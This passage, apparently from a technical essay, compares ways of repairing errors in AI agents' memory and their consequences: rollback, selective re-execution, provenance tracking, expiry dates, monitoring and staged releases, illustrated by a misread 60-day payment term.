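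Whatever a rollback leaves in place can cause the same failure again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a rollback that correctly restored an agent's surroundings to their state before it picked up a hand towel. But the agent kept its notes, which discouraged it from choosing a cloth, even though a cloth was a valid target. It immediately went wrong in the same way. This is only one case, but it resembles a memory rollback that leaves the 60-day figure in a buyer's open chat.

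### Redoing only the affected work

The third repair in the table follows an approach that computer security researchers developed before language-model agents existed. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a system called Retro to repair a computer after a break-in. During normal use, Retro takes periodic snapshots of files and logs which programs read and changed them. The repair then works like this:

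1. An administrator identifies the attacker's first action.
2. Retro restores the files that this action changed.
3. It reruns the legitimate actions that had used those files, now with clean inputs.
4. If an action's results change, Retro repeats the process for whatever relied on them.

Retro doesn't rerun actions whose relevant inputs haven't changed. For example, if the attacker added an account to the password file, Retro doesn't need to repeat Alice's login, because that login depended only on her own line in the file.

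Kim, Wang and colleagues tested Retro, a system that uses logs to undo break-ins, in ten scenarios. Six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo some work by hand. Logging slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and used 4 to 150 gigabytes of storage a day, depending on the workload. A spare processor core could remove the slowdown for a conference website. Retro deletes old logs when it needs space, so it can't directly undo a break-in that nobody notices until the logs are gone.

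This method is harder to apply to agents. When Retro reruns an ordinary program with the same inputs, it often gets the same result. A language model may word its answer differently or choose another action even with the same inputs, so a changed output doesn't prove that the faulty entry influenced the original.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted selective re-execution to agents in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their method follows recorded links from a faulty memory entry to the claims, plans, actions and new entries that depended on it. It keeps any step that a sound source also supports, then reruns the affected steps needed for the latest answer. They tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support.

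| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Failure returned | Correct and stayed correct | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every entry the task retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Reset the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model choose what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Redo the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

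The "failure returned" column gives the share of repaired cases that went wrong again when the researchers repeated the request with the repaired memory. Combined with the first column, it gives the share that stayed correct. By that measure, redoing only the affected steps did slightly worse than letting a model choose. Redoing nearly everything gave the most lasting repair but took about four times as many model calls. With the selective method, the failure returned most often (78.1%) when the system had failed to delete or replace an outdated entry.

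The researchers identified the faulty entries for every method, so these results don't measure how well the methods find faults. The cases also barely tested whether the method removes entries derived from faulty ones. Of 143 derived entries that might have needed removal, 141 had other support, and the method removed none. Its test of support is also lenient. For example, if one sound source backs the destination in a travel plan, the method keeps the whole plan, including a budget that came from the faulty entry.

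*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deals with descendants more directly. It withdraws every affected item before repair starts, rebuilds items from sources that are still valid, and returns each one to use only after checking it. Systems without this kind of repair exposed agents to invalid memory in 69.8% to 94.3% of cases. With it, exposure fell to zero, and the repair took 57% to 76% as much work as rebuilding everything.

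The zero depends on complete provenance, a record of where every item came from. If an employee reads the supplier overview and types "60 days" into a spreadsheet, no log connects the spreadsheet to the memory entry. Even a good log may cover only what happens inside the company's agent software.

### Payments that have already gone out

None of these repairs can change the fact that the two payments were late. Ding and colleagues distinguish between rolling back an agent's internal state, rolling back a half-finished workflow and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. They call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed, and undoing outside effects is rarer still.

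A system can at least identify the outside effects. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that wrongly believes an order qualifies for a refund. When someone retracts that belief, the paper's system also withdraws any customer profile based on it until the profile can be rebuilt. It marks reversible actions for reversal and lists a completed refund as an effect it can't undo. For the two late payments, the company could use such a list to contact the supplier and pay any interest due.

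The assistant also needs an accurate history of what happened. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that editing the log to show correct values, such as the right payment dates, can make things worse. They stopped agents at 319 points where a wrong value was already in place, then had two other models continue the work. A truthful note about the mistake raised the share of remaining items the models got right to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place but the history no longer showed it.

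The two edits also differed in position and apparent author, so honesty may not explain the whole difference. A second experiment varied whether a database change had actually taken effect. When it hadn't, a message reporting success rather than failure lowered the rate of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. The payment log should therefore keep the real dates, with a note about the misread contract.

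### What prevention changes

The harm from a fault depends on the share of requests it affects, how long it lasts and how many copies it makes. Different precautions reduce different ones of these factors.

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users before everyone else, so a fault affects a smaller share of users before engineers find it. This helps most when the detection delay doesn't depend on the number of users. Suppose a faulty change spoils 5% of answers and engineers need 10 days to find the cause. At 100,000 requests a day, a full release leads to 50,000 wrong answers and a release to 1% of users leads to 500. If the engineers rely on a fixed number of complaints, however, they may take longer to find the fault in the smaller release. Staged release also delays every good change, and it can make failures come and go, as the gradual database update did at Cloudflare.

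A company can limit who reads a new memory entry at first. In MemTX, for example, other agents normally can't see a new entry until it has passed several checks.

Monitoring shortens the delay in finding faults, especially broad ones. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers and checks the assistant's answers about 50 random suppliers every day. An error about one supplier would take 20 days to find on average. A router fault that spoils 5% of answers across all suppliers would have a 92% chance of producing at least one wrong answer in the first day's checks, although engineers would still have to tell it apart from an ordinary mistake. Checking 200 suppliers a day would cut the average wait for the single error to five days, but would take four times the work. The questions also have to reproduce the conditions that trigger the fault. Tests missed the Claude Code bug because it appeared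 only after an idle hour.

Expiry dates limit how long an entry can produce copies, which lowers the reproduction factor, g. *TRACE* (2026) gives each stored statement a period of validity, separate from its provenance. For example, after someone cancels a booking, the genuine confirmation still has a known source but is no longer valid. Expiry also removes correct entries. If 1 entry in 100 is wrong, the company loses 99 correct entries for each wrong one that expires, and the assistant has to look those facts up again.

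An expiry date works poorly if every copy gets a new one. Suppose entries last 30 days and the assistant writes the supplier overview on day 29. The error then survives until day 59, or longer if something copies the overview. If each copy keeps its source's expiry date, they all disappear on day 30, however quickly they were multiplying.

If errors are never removed from a memory, they can come to make up most of it. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied a memory to which an agent could only add records. False records grew to 99% of the memory with no attacker involved, because the agent kept adding more of them in good faith, based on what it had read.

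A check that blocks half the wrong copies before they enter the memory halves g, just as removing records twice as quickly would. MemTX checks the agent's confidence or the source's authority, and whether the entry is still valid, conflicts with other entries, or relies on anything that is being withdrawn. Across 90 test tasks and five language models, it was the only one of nine methods that never led to a harmful action. The researchers designed the tasks around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

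The original 60-day entry could pass these checks if the assistant was confident and nobody had saved another payment term for that supplier. Searching the contract for the number might not help, because "60 days" appears there as the notice period. A check would have to compare the entry with the payment clause to catch the error.

### When one fix is enough

Infrastructure faults can be easier to eliminate than scattered output errors, because correcting one component can stop a fault everywhere. Suppose 1,000 of a system's 100,000 daily answers are wrong for unrelated reasons. Checking every answer for one minute to find them would take about 1,667 hours, and the next day would bring another 1,000 errors. If one faulty ranking rule causes 1,000 wrong answers a day, engineers might spend 40 hours tracing it, but correcting that rule would prevent all of those errors from recurring.

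A shared cause also makes it easier to find the people affected. If the company knows that the rule was faulty from 3 to 12 June and has kept its logs, it can list every request that used the rule. Scattered mistakes have no common cause, so the company can't trace them this way.

This advantage comes from having one repeatable cause, so it can apply to the model's errors as well. If the model always confuses payment terms with notice periods, a new instruction or a better version may fix the mistake for every buyer. But a new version can get other questions wrong, and repairing a component can disrupt systems that already compensate for its errors.

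A single fix is most likely to be enough when engineers can reproduce the fault, the correction reaches every copy of the component, and the fault hasn't left wrong records or led to harmful actions. GPT-5's broken switcher came close to meeting these conditions, since it left little to clean up. Anthropic's token-selection bug was harder to fix because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

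Replacing the outdated contract file might take ten minutes, but reviewing its effects could take much longer. If buyers have already received 2,000 wrong answers and 5% of those led to a payment or a saved record, the company has 100 items to review. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours.
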